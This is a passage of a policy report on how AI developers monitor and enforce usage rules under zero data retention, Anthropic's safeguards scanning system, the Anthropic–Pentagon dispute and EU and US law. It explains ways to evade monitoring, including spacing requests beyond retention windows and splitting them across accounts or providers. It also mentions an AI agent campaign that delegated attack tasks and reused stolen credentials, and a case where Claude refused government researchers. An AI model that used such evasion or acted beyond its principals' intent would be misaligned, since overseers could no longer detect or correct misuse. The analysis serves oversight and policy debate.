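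An invented example shows how much a record helps. Suppose a harmful project needs four pieces of information, A, B, C and D, which all have ordinary uses. A provider has 100,000 honest accounts. In one month, 1 per cent of them ask for A, 1 per cent for B, and so on. One more account, whose user is planning the project, asks for all four.

A classifier that sees only the request for A can either allow it, which gives the attacker the piece, or block it, which denies about 1,000 honest accounts something they need. A better classifier would not help, because the attacker's request may be identical to an honest one.

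Now suppose the provider logs one line per request, with the account, the time and a label for the piece requested. If honest accounts asked for the pieces independently, the expected number asking for all four would be 100,000 × 0.01⁴, or 0.001. Real requests are not independent, since someone whose job involves A probably needs B as well. If 20 honest accounts ask for all four, the provider has 21 accounts to examine instead of about 1,000.

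The minimum record in this example contains no prompts. But the labels are useful only if the provider knew beforehand that the four pieces belonged together. If it learns this later, perhaps from a victim, it needs the original text to search past requests for them. Someone also has to tell the attacker from the 20 honest users, which is hard to do from labels. These are probably the best arguments for keeping the prompts.

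The attacker can also adapt by spreading out the requests. Four requests made 11 days apart span 33 days, so a provider that deletes its records after 30 days never has all four at once. If the attacker makes each request from a different account, the provider needs something that links the accounts, such as payment details. If the attacker sends two of the requests to a different developer's model, neither company has a record of all four.

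### Which checks survive

| Check | Zero data retention | Cloud host that stores traffic | Zero operator access | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on each request | Works | Works; the host may run it | Works if automated | Works, but someone must carry in updates |
| Patterns across an account | Only from labels or counts | Works | Works if software can read stored requests | Only the site can look |
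| Human review | Customer's staff only | Host's staff | Customer's staff only | Site's staff only |
| Report to the developer | Type of problem, without the text | Depends on the host's terms | Type of problem, without the text | None, unless someone carries it out |

Real products combine features from different columns. Bedrock's zero operator access has exceptions for certain models, and an AI Factory's link to AWS could carry an alert out of the customer's building.

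Hosts can also ask customers about their use of a model. If AWS detects a possible violation on Bedrock, it may email the customer to find out how it is using the model, and it may suspend a customer that does not reply.

### Why customers object to being read

Some customers have legal reasons to refuse to let a provider store their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A company that lets one more supplier store such data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts with them. Other customers, such as a software company whose prompts contain its source code, want to protect trade secrets. A stored copy could be stolen, and the law may require the provider to keep it longer.

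Some customers also do not trust the developer with their data. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, but customers cannot easily verify this. A supplier that sees how a business uses AI also learns a good deal about that business, even if no one at the supplier misuses the data.

These customers mostly accept monitoring. Banks already watch their own employees for signs of fraud, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) attributes the disagreement to who does the reviewing. Unlike reviewers at an AI company, a bank's compliance staff are cleared and trained to read its confidential files.

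### Exemptions at OpenAI and Microsoft

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and answers. Approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves their content out of the logs, or Zero Data Retention (ZDR), which also stops some API features from storing that content. In return, these customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

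The exemptions do not cover all data. OpenAI still keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can check them. Fine-tuning is not eligible for zero data retention, and training files stay on OpenAI's systems until the customer deletes them or they expire.

OpenAI can also withdraw an exemption for a particular customer and model by giving written notice. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that nobody reads unless required by law. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead have employees read the content that its classifiers flag. This lets OpenAI look more closely at a suspicious customer, though an attacker who receives the notice will know to stop.

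Microsoft has offered a similar exemption for OpenAI's models on Azure. Customers apply to modify abuse monitoring, and if Microsoft approves, it stops storing their prompts for abuse review and its employees no longer read them.

### Fable 5's retention rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. Business customers had to allow 30 days of data storage on every platform that sold Fable. The change did not affect consumers because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Business customers could keep ZDR by using a less capable model. Anthropic did not extend the storage requirement to its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

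Customers had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share" before they could use Fable on Bedrock. According to the AWS launch post, this setting allowed AWS to retain their prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic, which required human review as well as storage. The Bedrock console had no button for the setting, so customers had to change it through the API, according to AWS documentation.

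Many companies had chosen Bedrock so that their data would stay with Amazon. The security firm Securosis pointed out that Fable data would leave AWS's security boundary, and argued that Bedrock without that boundary was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. InfoQ (2026) reports a complaint from a critic named Farris that security teams had no advance notice. A company could block the sharing across its organisation, but AWS had put the instructions in an obscure part of its documentation. The setting was also logged separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a security team watching only the usual log would have missed an employee turning on data sharing.

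AWS has since changed who receives the data. Under its rules for Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores the traffic for up to 30 days and does not share it with Anthropic. Classifiers check all of the traffic, and AWS employees may read what is flagged. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic, and eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention.

Anthropic says Fable data on Google Cloud also stays in Google's cloud, but does not specify whether Google's employees review it. On Microsoft's Foundry, a company with ZDR had to open a separate Azure subscription for Fable.

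When the data stays with the cloud company, customers don't have to add another supplier. But Anthropic probably knows more than AWS about how people misuse Claude, and it can no longer read conversations on Bedrock to learn about new attacks.

Anthropic had expected the policy to be unpopular. Metz recounts in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company wrote in a report that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and in August OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its frontier models and previewed a system that could search for patterns without showing its employees the text.

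### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1 and began a public beta in late November. The name "zero data retention" is a little misleading here, because somebody still has to keep the prompts and answers for 30 days. EFS lets the customer keep them in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the data reach the customer's storage.

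Anthropic's software then searches the stored conversations. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for the company's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs this software in occasional 15-minute scans. On Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the data never leave the cloud provider's environment. For customers who buy directly from Anthropic, the company presumably operates more of the system, but its employees still cannot read the conversations.

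The software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. In September, Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Scanning stored conversations is more likely to connect those sessions than checking each request separately.

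If the software detects possible misuse, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer can retrieve the case from its storage or feed it into its existing security software, then look up the conversations and decide what to do. In September, Anthropic said that flags would go directly to the customer. Turow has since explained that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the data behind it.

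Anthropic does not charge for EFS, though customers pay for their storage. The beta does not yet cover Microsoft Foundry. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with ZDR for their own internal applications, on Bedrock until December 31, 2026. During that time, Anthropic does not have the stored record it considered necessary in June. It may trust these customers, but it had also warned that attackers steal credentials from this kind of company.

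#### Who acts on an alert

EFS seems well suited to detecting the use of stolen credentials. Requests made with a stolen key look normal individually, and the customer is the victim, so it has a strong reason to act on an alert. If customers had received alerts about the keys that Storm-2139 resold, they could have cancelled those keys.

The arrangement works less well if the customer is the attacker. The full evidence then goes to the people Anthropic would want to investigate, while Anthropic gets only an alert. Anthropic can still enforce its rules against customers with ZDR, including by cutting off access, but it would have to do so without reading the conversations. The customer also controls the keys and the storage, so it might try to delete the record or lock the software out. Anthropic could suspend the account if a scan fails, though it has not published a rule for this.

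The software could also flag an honest customer by mistake, and Anthropic's announcement of EFS describes no way to appeal. The customer has the conversations and could offer to share them. OpenAI plans to handle appeals this way in its similar system, Private Safety Processing, where the company receives only the type and severity of a problem (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while its model processes them.

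Customers also need staff to review the alerts. A large bank has a security team that works around the clock, but a small company may have no one available overnight who can tell an attack from a routine software test.

#### What nobody has tested

More than 100 customers helped design EFS, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of a security group for large financial companies worked on questions such as who holds the keys and when a person may look at the data. Their involvement is useful evidence that banks can accept the system, but weak evidence that it catches attackers. Help Net Security describes their input as design feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers.

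Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or result from an outside test. It also omits the length of the period the software examines at once. If the software examined only a week of traffic at a time, an attacker could make one request every eight days and no two would be examined together. Help Net Security notes that the company has not argued that 30 days is the right amount of data to keep.

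It is also unclear whether the software can connect activity across customers' storage. An attacker with credentials stolen from two companies could split a project between them. Anthropic could compare alerts from both companies, but only if each half of the project looked suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

Outside testers would not need access to any real customer's data. They could set up several accounts, fill them with ordinary work, and run harmless imitations of split attacks at different speeds. They could then count how many of these imitations the software detected and how many false alarms it produced.

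## Whether usage policies can be enforced against companies and governments

Monitoring can show a developer that a customer is probably misusing its model, but the developer's options then depend largely on contracts. The usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, has to bind people the developer never deals with and customers who may be more powerful than the developer. Anthropic faced the second problem in 2026, when the US military refused to accept two of the company's limits.

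### The chain of contracts

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends prompts to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud company, a reseller or another firm's product. Most of them have never signed anything with Anthropic. Suppose a software company buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock and builds a search tool for the police, and a detective uses the tool to track a suspect's movements. The policy forbids this, but only the software company has agreed to Anthropic's terms. The police department's contract is with the software company.

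Developers therefore hold the business customer responsible for everyone who uses the model through it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms", and the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. An older version of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock asked customers only for "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its abuse logs responsible for their users' compliance, and AWS's customer agreement treats an end user's actions as the customer's own.

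Anthropic's standard terms give it no general right to inspect a customer's systems, but the customer "must cooperate with reasonable requests for information", including questions about who it is and how it uses Claude. A dishonest customer can answer falsely, and Anthropic may have little information to check the answer against if the customer uses Claude through a cloud company. Under the older Bedrock terms, AWS told Anthropic how much a customer used Claude and whether someone had submitted harmful content, but did not pass on the prompts. Anthropic had a similar arrangement for Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024).

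Suspension is much easier, because Anthropic can cut off a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that someone is breaking the policy, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. A blog post, *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, relays a Tom's Hardware report that Belo, an Argentine start-up, lost more than 60 Claude accounts after a notice it considered vague. Because Anthropic can act this quickly against a small firm, it will sometimes suspend one that has not broken the policy.

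Damages are a weaker threat. Each side is generally liable for no more than the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months", and neither can claim lost profits. If the software company pays $600,000 a year, Anthropic can recover at most $600,000 for a breach of the policy. Anthropic would also have to show a loss, but the detective's tracking harms the suspect and probably earned Anthropic a few dollars in fees.

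The cap does not cover indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's legal costs and damages. If the suspect sued Anthropic over the tracking, the software company would have to defend the case and pay any judgment, however large. This gives the company a good reason to supervise its users, though the risk arises only if the suspect learns of the tracking. Disputes between Anthropic and the customer go to private arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin, but either side can still seek an injunction against the other.

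### Who can negotiate an exception

The standard agreement allows changes that both sides sign, so a customer with enough bargaining power can ask for different terms. Anthropic also publishes an exception for governments. The company may adapt its limits to an agency's mission and legal powers if it thinks the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of letting selected agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence. Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, whether it will keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards it has, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces. These questions are sensible, but most concern the agency's character and institutions before it gets the model, so they do little to help Anthropic detect a breach afterwards.

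Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* cites a Semafor report that Anthropic's surveillance rules had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Anthropic's terms for US agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft still incorporate the usage policy.

### What enforcement needs

To enforce a usage policy, a developer must learn of a breach and be able to prove it. It also needs a remedy that outweighs the customer's gain from the forbidden use, and it must be willing to lose the customer. The table shows how well each form of hosting meets these conditions.

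| Where the model runs | Notice of a breach | Proof | A remedy that hurts | Willingness to lose the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Good, weaker without stored prompts | Good if someone stored the prompts | Immediate cut-off | Usually high, because most customers are small |
| Cloud company | Depends on what the host reports | The host or customer has it | Cut-off through the host | The host has to be willing too |
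| Customer's building, with AWS operating the machines | Alerts at best | The customer has it | Cut-off over a cable the customer can unplug | AWS and the developer both lose a large sale |
| Classified cloud, with the developer's own safeguards | Possible | Secret | Cut-off, at a high political price | Doubtful |
| Machines a government operates | Only what the government shows | Secret | No further models | Doubtful |
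| Machines a licensed company operates | A leak, an employee or the press | A court can demand it | A lawsuit, no further models | Depends on the size of the licence |

Enforcement is only as strong as the weakest of the four entries in a row of the table. A developer willing to enforce its policy won't know about a violation if it has no logs, and even complete logs won't lead it to act against a customer it depends on. Belo's case was easy for Anthropic in all four respects. Enforcement against a defence ministry with its own copy of a model is difficult in nearly all of them, and the developer may also need the ministry's goodwill for export licences or new data centres.

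### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what went wrong.

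The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, under a looser policy than the public one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. Once it had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Software on Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

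In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing all lawful uses.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

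Two incidents made the talks worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic's leaders suggesting in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would hear it as having to ask a supplier for permission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

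On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second implies that the military needs it.

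Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on March 3, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying certain national security systems, directly or through contractors. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

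### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. One law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA.

The California court blocked the government's measures in March while the first case continued, and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair process. The government's justification was essentially a four-page memo, which Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

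Michael at first claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. The government dropped that claim because Anthropic showed that it had no such access. The company's lack of control over Claude Gov made its policy hard to enforce, but it was also one of its best arguments in court. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new model before they approve it.

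The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused in April to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

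On September 25, the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read FASCSA as requiring only a reasonable concern, not bad intent. The judges did not dispute Lin's view that Anthropic had no such intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malice.

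The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin had examined what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

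This reasoning could apply to many developers besides Anthropic. Every developer trains its own models, most models refuse some requests, and a developer that issues updates can influence what the next version does. If that is enough for a designation, a supplier's safeguards can become a reason to exclude it. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument to the court in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wrote that no company could promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

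On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

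Going into December 2026, Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts under FASCSA, while the California ruling protects it from the wider ban. After the first split decisions in April, MeriTalk explained that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. The exclusion is incomplete in practice, since the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had permission in August to keep experimenting with Mythos.

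Michael defended the designation on television on November 20. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complains that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's public usage policy bans both, but the company had offered the Pentagon much looser terms. His complaint makes more sense for a weapons manufacturer that buys Claude as an ordinary business customer, since it would be bound by the full public policy.

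Anthropic could afford this dispute better than most suppliers. It told the California court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. A smaller company with the same principles might have had to give in.

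### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI said it would not allow mass domestic surveillance or let its models direct autonomous weapons. But the part of the contract it published permits "all lawful purposes", and the weapons limit applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A change in Pentagon policy could therefore narrow that limit without breaching the contract. OpenAI later added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, again referring to existing law.

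OpenAI relies more on keeping control of its safeguards in the classified cloud, where its classifiers might detect a breach. It has also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. On paper, this is considerably better than the arrangement for Claude Gov.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a rival who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, but there are reasons to doubt how much a classifier can detect. If an analyst asks a model to summarise the movements of 10,000 phones, the prompt may not show whether the owners are American or how the agency got the data. If a model ranks targets, a classifier can't detect whether an officer will study the list or approve it in two seconds. OpenAI's engineers with security clearances could ask about such things, but the Pentagon would decide what to show them.

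OpenAI would also have to be willing to enforce its policies. The government threatened to exclude Anthropic from all military business for insisting on limits before signing. If OpenAI ended a contract during a war because of secret evidence it could not publish, the government would probably respond more harshly.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The government mainly argues that military authority belongs to the president, whom voters elect, and that nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in April that this authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, adds that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product.

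The Pentagon also claimed that it did not want to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Accepting the two limits could still have restricted the Pentagon, because someone would have to interpret them. For example, a naval gun might fire at approaching boats faster than a sailor could approve each shot. Anthropic might consider this autonomous warfare, while an admiral might consider it ordinary self-defence.

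Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. His argument was about what Anthropic should sell. A manufacturer that knows its product fails under certain conditions can reasonably refuse to supply it for use in those conditions, and Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. This is a good reason for the weapons limit while Claude is unreliable, but a weaker one if Claude becomes more reliable.

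The argument for the surveillance limit is different: the law is out of date. An agency might lawfully buy location records from data brokers and have a model combine them into a file on every adult in a city. Without AI, this would take an enormous staff, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. Congress would be better placed to settle the question. Until it does, "all lawful uses" includes anything that AI has made practical but the law does not yet forbid, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to judge what is lawful.

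The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. If the dispute had ended there, the Pentagon would have bought from OpenAI, and Anthropic would have lost one contract. The lawsuits are about what the government did beyond choosing another supplier.

### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

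In August 2025, The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft said that its terms prohibited such use and ordered a review.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 that the reviewers had used the company's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages. The company did not read the ministry's files. The records showed how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. These findings supported parts of the newspaper's report, and Microsoft then disabled the subscriptions involved.

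This suggests that privacy doesn't make enforcement impossible. A host can learn a good deal from its billing records, and a model's host knows how many tokens a customer buys and when. But Microsoft acted on information from journalists and their sources. An earlier review, which it described in May, had found no evidence that the military had broken Microsoft's terms.

The decision also had very little effect outside Microsoft's own servers. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands soon after the August article, and that sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to supply the Israeli military with other services, including cybersecurity, so it gave up only part of a customer's business, which is much easier than giving up all of it.

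### Refusing, cutting off and suing

Anthropic refused two uses in advance, which required no logs or proof, only a willingness to lose a sale. But it had to guess how the customer would behave, and the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. Such a refusal stops a company's own model from being used for a purpose, but the customer may still use another company's model for it.

Microsoft cut off a service later, when it had evidence about a particular unit. This measure was more precise because it could leave the rest of the ministry's services running, but it depended on Microsoft owning the machines. Microsoft acknowledged in its May statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. It also has no usage bills for models running there.

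A lawsuit can reach people whose access the supplier cannot cut off. Microsoft tried this against Storm-2139, the network that resold stolen access to its AI services. Suing is slow, however, and the supplier has to prove its case. Anthropic sued to undo a punishment, not to make the military obey its policy, so its lawsuits are not an example of enforcement.

A lawsuit remains a serious threat to a company that breaks a developer's usage policy, even when the company runs the model on its own machines. A court can order the company to hand over its logs and delete the weights, and a company such as a bank has assets and a licence to lose. If a government runs the model on a classified network, the developer would struggle even to get evidence of a violation, because the prompts would be state secrets.

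A developer's remaining option is to refuse to deliver a model or its next version, but a government can pressure it to deliver. Hegseth raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and Trump threatened it with criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. Withholding an update also doesn't affect the copy already installed. According to CNBC, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. OpenAI would have the same problem with o3 at Los Alamos.

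## What the law asks of hosts and of those who modify a model

A law can bind hosts, resellers and customers' customers even if they haven't signed a contract. But so far, most AI rules in Europe and the United States are written for the company that trains a model. A company that later retrains or runs the model has few legal duties of its own, apart from American rules about chips.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

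The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the European market under their own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes the new model's provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training.

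The computing needed to train a model is usually proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of weights the same, so the test depends mostly on the amount of data. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and an insurer fine-tunes it on 5,000 claims letters of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That is 30 million tokens. To become a provider, the insurer would need a third of the original training, or 5 trillion tokens, which is about 167,000 times as much and would take over 800 million such letters.

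If the insurer doesn't know how much computing the developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the substitute is a tenth of the real threshold, which makes the test stricter. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so this job on a model with 500 billion weights would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. The substitute threshold for a model with systemic risk is roughly 37,000 times higher.

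According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. That threshold is a reasonable sign of new capabilities but a poor sign of lost safeguards, since Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals with 10 examples. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing a frontier model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk. But a company that relied on the FAQ's wording would have a good defence.

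The Commission says that few modifications now meet its test, but it expects the number to grow. Amazon's Nova Forge is a likely source of such cases, because its customers join the training partway. A customer that started from a copy saved halfway through and ran the second half on its own mixture of data would be well over the test's one-third threshold. However, Amazon keeps the weights, and the Commission thinks control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model through an API. If Amazon counts as the modifier, there is no new provider, because further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

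Even above the threshold, a fine-tuner's duties cover only its own changes. It must document them, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified version.

### Securing weights in the EU

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse, and must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to do so, though providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

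Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and more specific than the law. Companies that sign it must decide which attackers their security is meant to withstand, and must include insiders. The code also covers encrypting weights, limiting who can access them and vetting the staff who can.

The duty to protect physical infrastructure is hard to carry out when another company owns the infrastructure. In the Commission's examples, a developer that uploads a model to another company's repository remains the provider, and the repository's owner does not become one. Amazon does more than a repository, since it runs Claude and sells the answers, but it sells them under Anthropic's name, so Anthropic is probably the only provider. Anthropic would then have a legal duty to secure buildings that Amazon owns, which it could carry out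 only through its contract with Amazon. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, does bind cloud companies directly, although it wasn't written specifically for model weights.

A developer still has these duties when its model runs on a customer's own infrastructure. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market when someone first makes it available in the EU by copying it onto a customer's infrastructure.

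A developer can avoid these obligations by clearly ruling out any use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes the provider and is supposed to protect the model's weights, even though it may never have had access to them.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that initiate or conduct the training of a frontier model (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

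This covers insiders, but it requires only a description and sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by honestly publishing a weak plan. There is also some doubt about whether "unreleased" covers closed models already on sale. It probably means weights that the developer has not made public, which would include Claude's, but a company could argue that it means only models nobody can use yet.

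Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so developers don't have to report a theft that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

SB 53 imposes no duties on companies that only host a model or only build a product on one. A bank that fine-tunes Claude could be said to "conduct training", and many banks have revenue above $500 million, but applying the law to them on that basis would be a stretch because it is aimed at companies that build frontier models. The legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But it was thinking more of other developers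 than of other companies that hold the same weights.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is also written for large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### The export control that never applied

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, created a control category for model weights, 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the category covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and fine-tuning counted towards the total. Sending their weights to any other country would have required a licence.

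The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model trained with less computing power than the best open one, so the threshold for closed models would have risen as open models grew. A company could retrain an open model and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

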